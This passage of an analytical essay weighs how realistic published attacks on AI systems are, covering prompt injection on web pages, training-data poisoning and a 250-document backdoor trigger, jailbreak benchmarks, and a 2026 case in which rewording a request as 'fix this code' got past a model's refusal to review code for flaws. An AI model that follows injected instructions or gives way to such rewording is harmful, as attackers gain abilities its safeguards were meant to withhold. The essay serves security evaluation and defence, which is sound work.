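Reports from later in 2026 describe more serious attempts. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The hidden payment instructions are good evidence of malicious intent, but they don't show that any agent paid.

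*Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes a US court filing that contained white text on a white background. Website owners used the same trick 25 years ago to influence search engines. Like the phishers who blurred logos, whoever hid the text in the filing applied an old trick to a new kind of software.

Google's results seem to conflict with the statement by Microsoft's security response team that prompt injection through outside material is among the most common techniques in real incidents. They could both be right, because Google looked at ordinary web pages, almost all of which have nothing to do with attacks, while Microsoft was describing actual incidents.

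Companies that sell these products don't expect the problem to go away. Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on." Google has an incentive to reassure its customers, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

Real attackers have taken up prompt injection, an attack that researchers described, but so far mostly in simple forms. The low effort required probably explains much of this. Anyone who can edit a web page can try a prompt injection without querying the model or having its weights or gradients. Its spread doesn't suggest that attackers will also adopt attacks that need those things.

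### Poisoning

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users taught it to write racist tweets. This is the best-known case of poisoning, but Raff and colleagues exclude it because the users did this without any algorithm. It still belongs among documented attacks, because Tay was a deployed system and its users deliberately corrupted the data it learned from. Microsoft could have made the attack much harder by having someone review what Tay learned before each update.

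Apart from Tay, almost no poisoning of deployed systems has been documented. Raff and colleagues looked for poisoning by attackers who lacked full knowledge of the system and found no case. They also cite a 2022 survey of poisoning research by Wang and colleagues that found no real-life example. Raff and colleagues treat the planted data in the dispute over search results as a defensive use of poisoning, since it lets the victim find out whether someone is copying it.

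The "poisoned memory" attack in one of the July 2026 demonstrations changes what an agent has stored for later use, not the data its model was trained on.

Poisoning is harder to notice than a phishing page or a hidden prompt. The tampering may happen months before it has any effect, at a source the victim doesn't control, and the result may look like an ordinary error. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for evasion. Still, companies that name poisoning as the attack they fear most can cite few documented cases besides Tay.

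### Why an empty record proves little

Suppose that each attack has a probability r of ending up in a public record. The probability that N independent attacks leave no record at all is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

If each attack had a 1% chance of being recorded, 100 attacks would leave no record 37% of the time. It would take about 300 attacks to bring that down to 5%. Nobody knows the true chance, but there are good reasons to think it is low. A company whose model has been fooled gains little by telling its customers, and it may never find out. The AI Incident Database relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases, and they can submit only what they have heard about. Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks go unreported.

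The same lack of reporting should hide simple attacks too, yet researchers found many of them as soon as they examined phishing pages and forum posts. Comparing methods within one set of attacks is therefore better evidence than an empty database search. But the comparison isn't fair, because optimized attacks are harder to recognize than simple ones. A phisher might blur a logo on a hunch, or a program might test hundreds of versions and keep the one that works, and the two pages could look identical.

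Prompt injection is easier to document than a gradient-based attack because an investigator can read the hidden instruction and usually see what its author wanted. This may partly explain why there are many recorded prompt injections but no confirmed gradient-based attacks. It also means a company can't take the attack rate for its break-even calculation from these databases.

### What forensics and incident reports could settle

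Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that digital forensics could help show how an attacker made an input. An investigator could repeatedly replace the noise in an image with random noise of the same strength and rerun the filter. If the filter usually still fails, the attacker didn't need to optimize the noise. If it fails only with the original noise, optimization becomes more likely. Yahoo's filter is public, so researchers could try this on the 2,130 noisy images from the Chinese sites.

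Such a test would also need the images that the filters blocked. An advertiser might post a thousand copies with different random noise and lose most of them. The noise in the surviving copies would be unusually effective even though nobody had computed a gradient. Company logs could distinguish some of these cases by showing whether a series of near-identical images came first. A transfer attack would leave no such series, so investigators might still need the attacker's own software to be sure.

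Incident reports would be more useful if they used a standard format to record the attacker's goal and access, the number of attempts, the component that failed, the resulting harm, and whether the attack was malicious or a demonstration. For prompt injection, the most important missing fact is whether the agent followed the injected instructions.

Companies would also have to report how many inputs they checked, even when they found no attacks. If several phishing vendors each examined a random sample of all the pages they scan, not just those their detector was unsure about, they could find attacks that the detector had misclassified with high confidence. They could send the results confidentially to a shared body, which would give them less reason to stay silent.

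## How overstated and understated results mislead deployers

A company that can't get an attack rate from incident databases may turn to the success rates in research papers, but these can mislead it. Some are false because the experiment did not measure what it was meant to measure. Others are true for the experiment but wrong for a product used under different conditions, and can make its risk look larger or smaller than it is.

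### From 90% to 4.5%, and back up to 99%

Suppose a paper reports that an attack beats a classifier of harmful images 90% of the time. A website runs this classifier behind three other layers, much as Facebook does, and those layers let through 20%, 50% and 50% of the attacker's attempts. If the layers work independently, one attempt gets past all of them with probability

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

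A manager who takes 90% as the risk of each attempt overstates it by a factor of 20. But an attacker can usually try again, and the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.045)ⁿ.

An attack that works 4.5% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. A manager who dismisses the attack because of its low success rate per attempt underestimates the risk.

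The calculation makes two independence assumptions, the first of which is that the layers fail independently of each other. An attacker with a genuine, long-standing account may get past all three outer layers for the same reason, which would make the true rate higher than 4.5%. If the layers catch different kinds of attempt, the true rate is lower. The four percentages alone are consistent with any rate from zero to 20%.

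The second assumption is about repeated attempts, and it matters even more. All three rows below start from the same 4.5%.

| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 99% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attacker's access for good | 32% |
| The method always works for 4.5% of attackers and never for the rest | 4.5% |

An attacker who learns from failures would succeed sooner than the first row suggests. A company therefore needs to know what happens after a failed attempt, but attack papers rarely cover this because they test the model alone.

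Now suppose the paper was wrong and the attack beats the classifier only 9% of the time. Each attempt then succeeds 0.45% of the time, and 100 independent attempts have a 36% chance of at least one success. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is back to 99%. A tenfold exaggeration means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a serious obstacle for someone who emails a malicious file and waits three days for a result, but a minor one for someone whose script can send thousands of queries unnoticed.

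### Dates that gave the answer away

Some membership inference results for language models probably measured the wrong thing. In a sound test, researchers divide a set of records at random, train a model on one part and see whether the attack can tell the two parts apart. Training a large language model just for this is too expensive, so some researchers used models that companies had already released. They treated text from before each model's training cutoff as likely members of the training data, and text from after it as likely non-members.

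Researchers usually report the result of a membership inference attack as an AUC, the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen member of the training set a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested whether membership could be predicted without access to the language model that the original attack had targeted. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier only on counts of common words in 80% of the documents, then tested it on the other 20%.

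| Documents | AUC of the original attack | AUC of word counts alone | Words that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on events | 0.74 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| Copyrighted books | 0.88 | 0.94 | "didn", "wasn" |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | At least 0.97 | "gutenberg", "ebook" |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2007, 2010 |

The word counts did at least as well every time. Articles about events usually give the date, so a classifier can separate old articles from new ones without any information about a model's training. Meeus had also led one of the two papers that introduced this way of testing. That paper had tried to avoid the problem by choosing books first published in the same period, but the standard text that Project Gutenberg adds to its books had changed over time. Removing the first and last tenth of each book still left an AUC of 0.89.

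These figures mean that nobody can tell how much memorization contributed to the attacks' scores. It may have contributed something, so the figures don't prove that the attacks fail. Meeus and colleagues found at least ten later attacks that used data of this kind, so comparisons between those attacks are unreliable too.

Other researchers have used the same datasets to test protective measures, such as methods for making a model "unlearn" part of its training data. Suppose a company removes a customer's records from a model and runs one of these attacks to check. If the attack mostly responds to dates, its score could stay high after a successful removal, and the company might abandon a method that works. A publisher could also wrongly accuse a developer of training on its book because of a score that reflected the book's formatting.

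A random split avoids the problem with dates but can make an attack look too weak. Meeus and colleagues cite work by Duan and colleagues on an open dataset that its creators had split at random. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles set aside for testing also appeared in the training data. For computer code, the figure was 76.9%. Flagging such a document as familiar counts as an error, even though the model has seen much of its text.

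### Jailbreaks that don't help anyone

Tests of jailbreaks can count useless answers as successes. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) grew out of an attempt to reproduce that result. When Souly and colleagues tried the method, the model answered, but too vaguely to help anyone do harm.

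Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests and a stricter way of scoring the answers. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets a mark from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and another for how convincing it is, and its score is

(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8.

An answer that gets the lowest mark on both criteria scores zero, the same as a refusal, and one with two middling marks scores 0.5. These scores agreed with human judgments better than earlier methods did, and many published jailbreaks did far worse on the benchmark than originally reported.

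The team also found that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. When they applied the same jailbreaks to ordinary knowledge questions, GPT-4 answered fewer correctly. A user who writes in a rare language or a code to avoid a refusal may therefore get a worse answer than the model could give in plain English.

A company should test what a user actually gains from a jailbreak, but it can't keep relying on a low score from 2024. A newer model may understand Scots Gaelic well, so a jailbreak that once produced vague answers could become useful without being changed.

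### One photograph at a time

Some real privacy attacks on federated learning depend on conditions that many systems don't meet. In a gradient inversion attack, for example, the attacker sees the updates that a phone sends for the shared model and tries to reconstruct the photographs used to compute them.

The attack is easiest when each change comes from one photograph, which researchers call a batch size of one. Suppose that the first layer of the model multiplies the photograph x by some weights and adds a constant, called the bias. The gradient for the weights of one unit is δx, where δ is the error signal that reaches the unit, and the gradient for its bias is δ. Dividing the first by the second gives x, the original photograph. With several photographs in the batch, the same division gives

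(δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …) / (δ₁ + δ₂ + …),

which is a blend of them. Attacks on other kinds of network use a search instead of a division, but they too have to separate photographs that the phone has already mixed together.

Two SoK papers from the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium discuss how much these conditions matter. According to Zhang, *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks are often strongest in very favorable conditions, such as a batch size of one. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the attacks pose "limited threats" to practical systems.

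*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that leading attacks assumed the attacker knew the images' private labels and certain statistics about the batch. Without this information, the attacks were much weaker.

But the 2021 paper also concluded that batch sizes below 32 were unsafe against the strongest attack, even with some weak defenses. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same symposium as the two SoKs, describes an attack for "realistic" settings, so the question is still open. A phone app that combines hundreds of examples may be at little risk from an attack that still works on a clinic contributing ten scans at a time, and the clinic would be wrong to take "limited threats" to mean that it is safe.

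### Stop signs that a car remembers

Research on traffic sign attacks had a similar gap between the model and the product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS 2025) tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they did not carry over well to other cars. The overall success rate was therefore much lower than readers of the earlier papers would expect.

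The team attributes much of the difference to what it calls spatial memorization. Many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's location. An attacker who wants to hide a real stop sign therefore has to keep the car from detecting it even briefly during the approach.

Suppose that a sign is visible in 50 independent video frames. A pattern that hides the sign in 95% of frames has a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of hiding it in all of them. But a fake sign that fools the model in only 5% of frames has a 92% chance of fooling it at least once, and the car may then remember the fake. Real frames are not independent, because they share the same light and much the same angle, and a car may require several detections before it reacts. Even so, a carmaker that ranked these two attacks by their success per frame would put them in the wrong order.

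The paper supports the critics' argument that researchers should test whole systems. It doesn't support the conclusion that whole systems are always safer than their models, since the same feature makes one attack harder and another easier.

### The dangers of underclaiming

Researchers who are tired of exaggerated claims about AI can overcorrect by understating what it can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman warned colleagues against describing the failures of language systems too broadly. One of his examples is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding a distracting sentence to the text. Later authors cited the paper as evidence about language models in general, although newer systems handled the trick much better.

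The 2017 result was true, but those later authors overstated how well the attack worked on current systems and so understated what those systems could do. Bowman worried that researchers would lose credibility and that people would be unprepared for the effects of capable systems. For example, a company that believes its model is too unreliable for complicated tasks may see little need to restrict what the model can do with a customer's files.

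Bowman was writing about language systems as a whole, but attack research has the same problem with old results. A defender needs to know which model the researchers tested, when they tested it, and whether anyone has repeated the test since.

### Sixty dollars and 250 documents

Papers that assume the attacker can change 10% to 30% of the training data may have made poisoning look harder than it is. A company that finds it implausible for an outsider to control a tenth of its data could reasonably dismiss those papers, and might then dismiss poisoning altogether.

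*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone could tamper with a much smaller share cheaply. The creators of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses instead of the images, which each user downloads later. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. The team calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large datasets for $60. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images.

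The team also described an attack on Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of its articles that developers use as training data. An editor who knows roughly when Wikipedia will copy a page can change it just beforehand, so that the copy contains the change even if another editor soon removes it. The team estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles this way if nobody took countermeasures. Both problems have fairly simple remedies. Dataset creators can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, and Wikipedia can copy its pages in an unpredictable order.

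In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute questioned whether poisoning should be measured as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The text included poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size tested, but 100 did not work reliably.

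The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same amount of poisoned text made up a much smaller share of its training data, 0.00016%. A company that assumed an attacker needed to poison 0.1% would have overestimated the required amount by a factor of about 600. It might also have assumed that a larger dataset offers more protection, which was not the case in these experiments.

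The two studies make poisoning look much more feasible, but combining them into a forecast would be a mistake. The $60 attack concerned images, while the 250 documents were text. Making a model produce gibberish is also easier than making it covertly help an attacker, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A developer's filters may remove the poisoned text before training, and documented cases of poisoning are still rare.

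The studies weaken one reason a company might have for ignoring poisoning, the belief that an outsider could never control enough of the data. The company could take inexpensive precautions, such as checking the fingerprints of downloaded files, without assuming that an attack is likely.

### Thirty percent of what?

Forecasts about attacks can lose their qualifiers as people repeat them. In October 2019, the consulting firm Gartner predicted in its list of technology trends for 2020 that, through 2022, "30% of all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples to attack systems that use AI. People have since shortened this to 30% of cyberattacks, which would be far more attacks.

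The shorter version was almost certainly wrong. Ordinary phishing and malware were widespread in 2022, while Apruzzese and colleagues found only a handful of possibly relevant reports when they searched the AI Incident Database that August. The original version is hard to check because Gartner's phrase "AI cyberattacks" could mean attacks on AI systems or attacks that use AI, and nobody kept a count of either. If there were only ten such attacks, three of the predicted kind would have been enough to make the forecast true.

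Even a correct forecast of this kind would be dangerous to use in a budget, because the break-even calculation of Raff and colleagues uses attacks on the model as a share of all inputs, not just of the malicious ones. Suppose that 1% of a company's inputs are malicious and 30% of those target the model, so that attacks on the model make up 0.3% of all inputs. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error and the current model is 95% accurate, the company should give up at most 2.8 points of accuracy for a robust model. A manager who entered 30% instead of 0.3% would accept a loss of up to 77 points.

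### "Fix this code"

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's AI models after learning of a jailbreak that critics consider badly overstated. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, who could use it to defend their systems.

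Researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. The security specialist Katie Moussouris, who read their report at Anthropic's request, describes the method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

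Amazon contacted government officials on June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before making Mythos 5 or Fable 5 available to any foreign national, including its own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality on short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, confirms that the controls were lifted after a review by the department.

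The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not provide details of the threat. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

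It is also unclear how much the decision depended on the jailbreak, which was probably a main reason but perhaps not the only one. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the order gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. But Sacks presented the unfixed jailbreak as the reason for the order and said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched it.

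The evidence that it was minor comes from a comparison like the one Meeus and colleagues made with word counts. If someone can get the same result without the model, the result is little evidence that the model is dangerous. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter.

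Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and it chose Moussouris as a reviewer, although she says it did not pay her. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so Amazon's side of the technical argument is missing from the public debate.

The government's best argument is that it had to consider what the bypass might lead to, not only what the researchers had done with it. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. By that standard, the main question was whether the bypass gave users abilities that only Mythos had. Kahn writes that it did not unlock the strongest of them, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack. The government has published nothing that shows otherwise. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress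 asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations and asked whether other public models had the same capability.

On this evidence, the bypass was real, but officials overstated it if they took it as proof that Mythos's special abilities were available to the public. Some critics, however, understated it. Moussouris wrote that the behavior was "not a guardrail bypass", although the model had refused a request and then did much the same work once the researchers reworded it. Kahn points out that the model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for flaws.

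Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. She was right that a fix would have a drawback. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. Even a 1% failure rate would give an attacker a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic says the answers that get past the filter are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse, which makes repeated attempts riskier.

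The decision cut off defenders' access to the models along with everyone else's, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented and warns that the same reasoning could apply to other companies that sell AI over the internet.

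Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that companies score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The Amazon technique would score low on the first question, if Anthropic's tests are right, and high on the last, because the three words are now public. The proposal would make it harder to treat every jailbreak as equally serious. But none of the four questions covers the harm a response can cause, such as a stricter filter blocking honest work or customers losing a model for almost three weeks.

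## What checklists ask and whether they work

Anthropic's four questions about jailbreaks amount to a short checklist. Researchers have written longer ones for their own papers, mostly to catch flawed experiments. These lists mainly test rigor, meaning whether an experiment measured what its authors say it did. Few items test realism, so a paper can pass every test of rigor even if nobody has ever encountered the kind of attacker it assumes.

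### Catching an attack that is too weak

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes a checklist of about 25 main items for anyone who proposes a defense. Some guard against mistakes that can invalidate the whole result, while others matter only in special cases. Under the checklist, authors should state exactly what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They should also attack the complete defense, report its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and release their code and trained model. Releasing code saves critics a lot of work. The team that re-evaluated the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

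Several items test the attack, because a weak attack makes any defense look strong. For example, authors should keep raising the limit on pixel changes. Once the attacker can turn every image plain gray, a classifier with ten equally common categories should be right about 10% of the time. If it is still right 40% of the time, the attack is failing to find altered images that would fool the classifier.

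Authors should also combine their attacks image by image. Suppose that one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both on every image always succeeds. If f is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the correct figure is

mean over images x of [the lowest f(a(x)) for any attack a],

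and not the lowest of the attacks' separate averages.

The checklist covers the attacker's realism in a single line: authors who justify a defense on security grounds should use a threat model that realistically describes some adversary. Under two related items, authors should justify any limit on the size of a change to an input, and those who propose a general defense should also test it on rotated, shifted and noisy images. The checklist doesn't explain how to recognize a realistic adversary, though a footnote elsewhere in the paper expresses doubt that real attackers have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

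*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns readers not to treat the checklist as a pass/fail test. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 missed at least one.

### Ten pitfalls, mostly about data

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined a wider group of papers, including many that use machine learning to detect malware or intruders. They describe ten pitfalls:

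| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data doesn't represent what the system will meet in use |
| Label inaccuracy | The supposedly correct answers are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut unrelated to the task |
| Biased parameter selection | The authors tune the system on the test data |
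| Inappropriate baseline | The authors don't compare their method with simpler or established ones |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The score hides something important, such as false alarms |
| Base rate fallacy | The authors forget how rare attacks are when they interpret the score |
| Lab-only evaluation | The authors test only in a laboratory and don't discuss practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | The authors ignore attacks on the model itself |

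Sampling bias, the base rate fallacy and lab-only evaluation concern how realistic the data and test conditions are, not how realistic the attacker is. If a detector catches 99% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, and scans 100 harmless files for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. A company might find it unusable despite its impressive score.

Arp and colleagues also showed how much the source of the data can matter. They trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. In the first test, a Google Play web address was one of the detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app, so it had partly learned to recognize the store.

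The last pitfall in the table concerns the worst case more than realism. Arp and colleagues recommend precise threat models, adaptive attackers and white-box tests where possible. A paper with a plausible but weak attacker could therefore do worse on this item than one with an implausible but powerful attacker.

The team checked for these pitfalls in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over about ten years. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and data snooping 73%. Authors had discussed only 22% of all the problems found. Because the papers are older and the team chose them to cover a variety of topics, these percentages do not describe the field today.

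The reviewers also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of the 135 they contacted replied. Of these, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation was frequent in security papers. Those who replied may be more self-critical than those who didn't, but few of them seem to have thought the criticism unfair.

### Nine more for language models

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) list nine pitfalls in security research involving language models. They reviewed all 72 papers that met their criteria at eight security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of these papers study the security of language models, and the rest use the models for tasks such as finding flaws in code. For each paper, two of the team's 15 reviewers made separate assessments and then compared them.

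| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data taken from the internet for tampering | 20 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels the data and nobody checks its labels | 15 | 9 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 | 10 |
| Model collapse | Training on other models' output lowers quality | 10 | 0 |
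| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model never sees part of it | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The authors use one prompt for every model, or a poor one | 23 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors test one model and draw conclusions about others | 34 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | The authors don't say exactly which model they tested | 62 | 0 |

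All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, but this overstates the problem, because failing to identify a model precisely was enough to qualify 62 of them. Authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls. The total includes more than 70 pitfalls that reviewers thought likely but had no explicit evidence for. Excluding those raises the share to just over a fifth, which is still low.

The label "likely" needs care when applied to data leakage, because public test data isn't proof of leakage. Reviewers used that label for 27 of the 47 affected papers, typically because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. The team then checked one well-known collection of software flaws by giving seven models half of a text from it and asking for the rest. None of the models completed any of the 100 descriptions of code changes or the 100 pieces of code. A separate experiment by the team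 confirmed that leakage inflates scores when it does happen.

### Which GPT-3.5?

Model ambiguity and the surrogate fallacy matter most to a company deciding what to deploy. A name such as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" covers several versions, which Evertz and colleagues call snapshots. They gave models a secret key and ran 1,000 attempts to extract it from each snapshot, using 16 kinds of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. A paper that reported either rate for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" without naming the snapshot could mislead a reader about the other by a factor of more than three.

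The surrogate fallacy can cause larger errors. In the same experiment, the latest GPT-4o snapshot failed in only 0.2% of attempts, about one eightieth of the worse GPT-3.5 result. A claim about "OpenAI's models" based on GPT-3.5 would badly overstate the danger, and one based on GPT-4o would understate it for customers still using GPT-3.5.

Companies often compress open-weight models, storing each weight with fewer bits, to run them on cheaper hardware. Evertz and colleagues found that compression could change how secure a model was. In one packaged version of CodeLlama, attacks succeeded 18% of the time on the uncompressed model and 70% of the time at two bits per weight. They suggest that heavily compressed models are more vulnerable, but their results are mixed, and one version of Llama 2 resisted attacks best at two bits. A company should therefore test the exact version it plans to run.

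Authors can easily fix model ambiguity by giving the model's full version name, the date they used it, the compression level and the prompt. Avoiding the surrogate fallacy takes more work, because authors have to test more models or make a narrower claim.

### Scoring what an attacker can do

None of Arp's ten pitfalls or Evertz's nine covers whether an attacker would have the access that a paper assumes. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) designed a scoring method around this question for owners who know their system but not adversarial machine learning. The owner chooses one kind of attacker, such as a customer, and answers questions about what that attacker could see or change. The method converts most answers to numbers from 0 to 1.

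FRAME calculates an attack's feasibility by multiplying the scores for each thing the attack needs. Suppose a customer has little chance of getting the model's weights (0.1) but can easily put an object in front of the camera (0.9). An attack that needs both has a feasibility of 0.09. An attack that needs similar training data (0.8) instead of the weights has a feasibility of 0.72.

After rescaling the feasibility, FRAME combines it with two other numbers. For an attack that works in only one way, either digitally or physically, the score is

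risk = 10 × feasibility × published success rate × impact.

The success rate comes from a database of academic papers, with preference for experiments on similar systems. The impact rises with the number and severity of the possible harms. (The printed formula for impact appears to lack a leading "1 −", without which worse harms would lower the risk.)

FRAME's scores show only how feasible the attacks on a system are relative to one another. FRAME takes the logarithm of each attack's feasibility, then rescales the results so that the most feasible attack scores 1 and the least feasible scores 0. Feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 become almost exactly 1, 0.5 and 0, but so do 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, although each attack in the second set is only a tenth as feasible. A company can therefore use FRAME to decide which attack to deal with first, but not whether any attack is likely enough to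 justify a defense.

Its success rates also reproduce any errors in the papers. If a paper exaggerates an attack's success tenfold, the risk score is ten times too high. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract the rates and gave it an average accuracy score of 0.8 in a check of 50 records.

The evaluation of FRAME covered six real systems, including one that ranks product reviews for an online store. For that system, FRAME's top-ranked attack was to submit different versions of a review and see which ones the store displayed most prominently. This attack is believable and requires no gradients. Three experts rated FRAME's accuracy across the six systems at 9 out of 10 on average, but they had already seen its rankings. Asking them to rank the attacks themselves first would have been a better test.

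The experts noticed that the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs. That is a serious omission for any product that, like Facebook, blocks suspicious accounts.

FRAME's example of a defense also counts the attack's success rate twice. The review attack's original score, 5.98, already includes a success rate. To show the effect of robust training, FRAME multiplies this score by the 30% success rate that remained after training, which lowers it to 1.80 and moves the attack from first place to fourth. If the original success rate had been 60%, the drop to 30% should only have halved the score, to 2.99, and left the attack in first place.

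### Stickers on a stop sign

In an invented example, a paper's abstract reads, "Cheap stickers cause self-driving cars to run stop signs 92% of the time." The researchers had full access to an open classifier and used it to design five sets of stickers. They put each set on a stop sign in a parking lot and took 100 photographs from five meters away in daylight. The classifier misread 460 of the 500 photographs.

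The paper could pass most tests of rigor. The table below applies six questions about realism, adapted from the lists above and from the USENIX rule on threat models.

| Question | Source | The paper's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do this, and why in this way? | *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, USENIX | Someone who wants to cause a crash |
| What must they know and be able to reach? | Shapira and colleagues | The classifier's weights and a stop sign |
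| How many attempts do they need? | Experts who reviewed FRAME | Not stated |
| Is the tested model the one in the claim? | Evertz and colleagues | No, the claim is about cars |
| Do the tests match the conditions of use? | Arp and colleagues | No, the camera never moved |
| Does something simpler work as well? | Arp and colleagues | Not tested |

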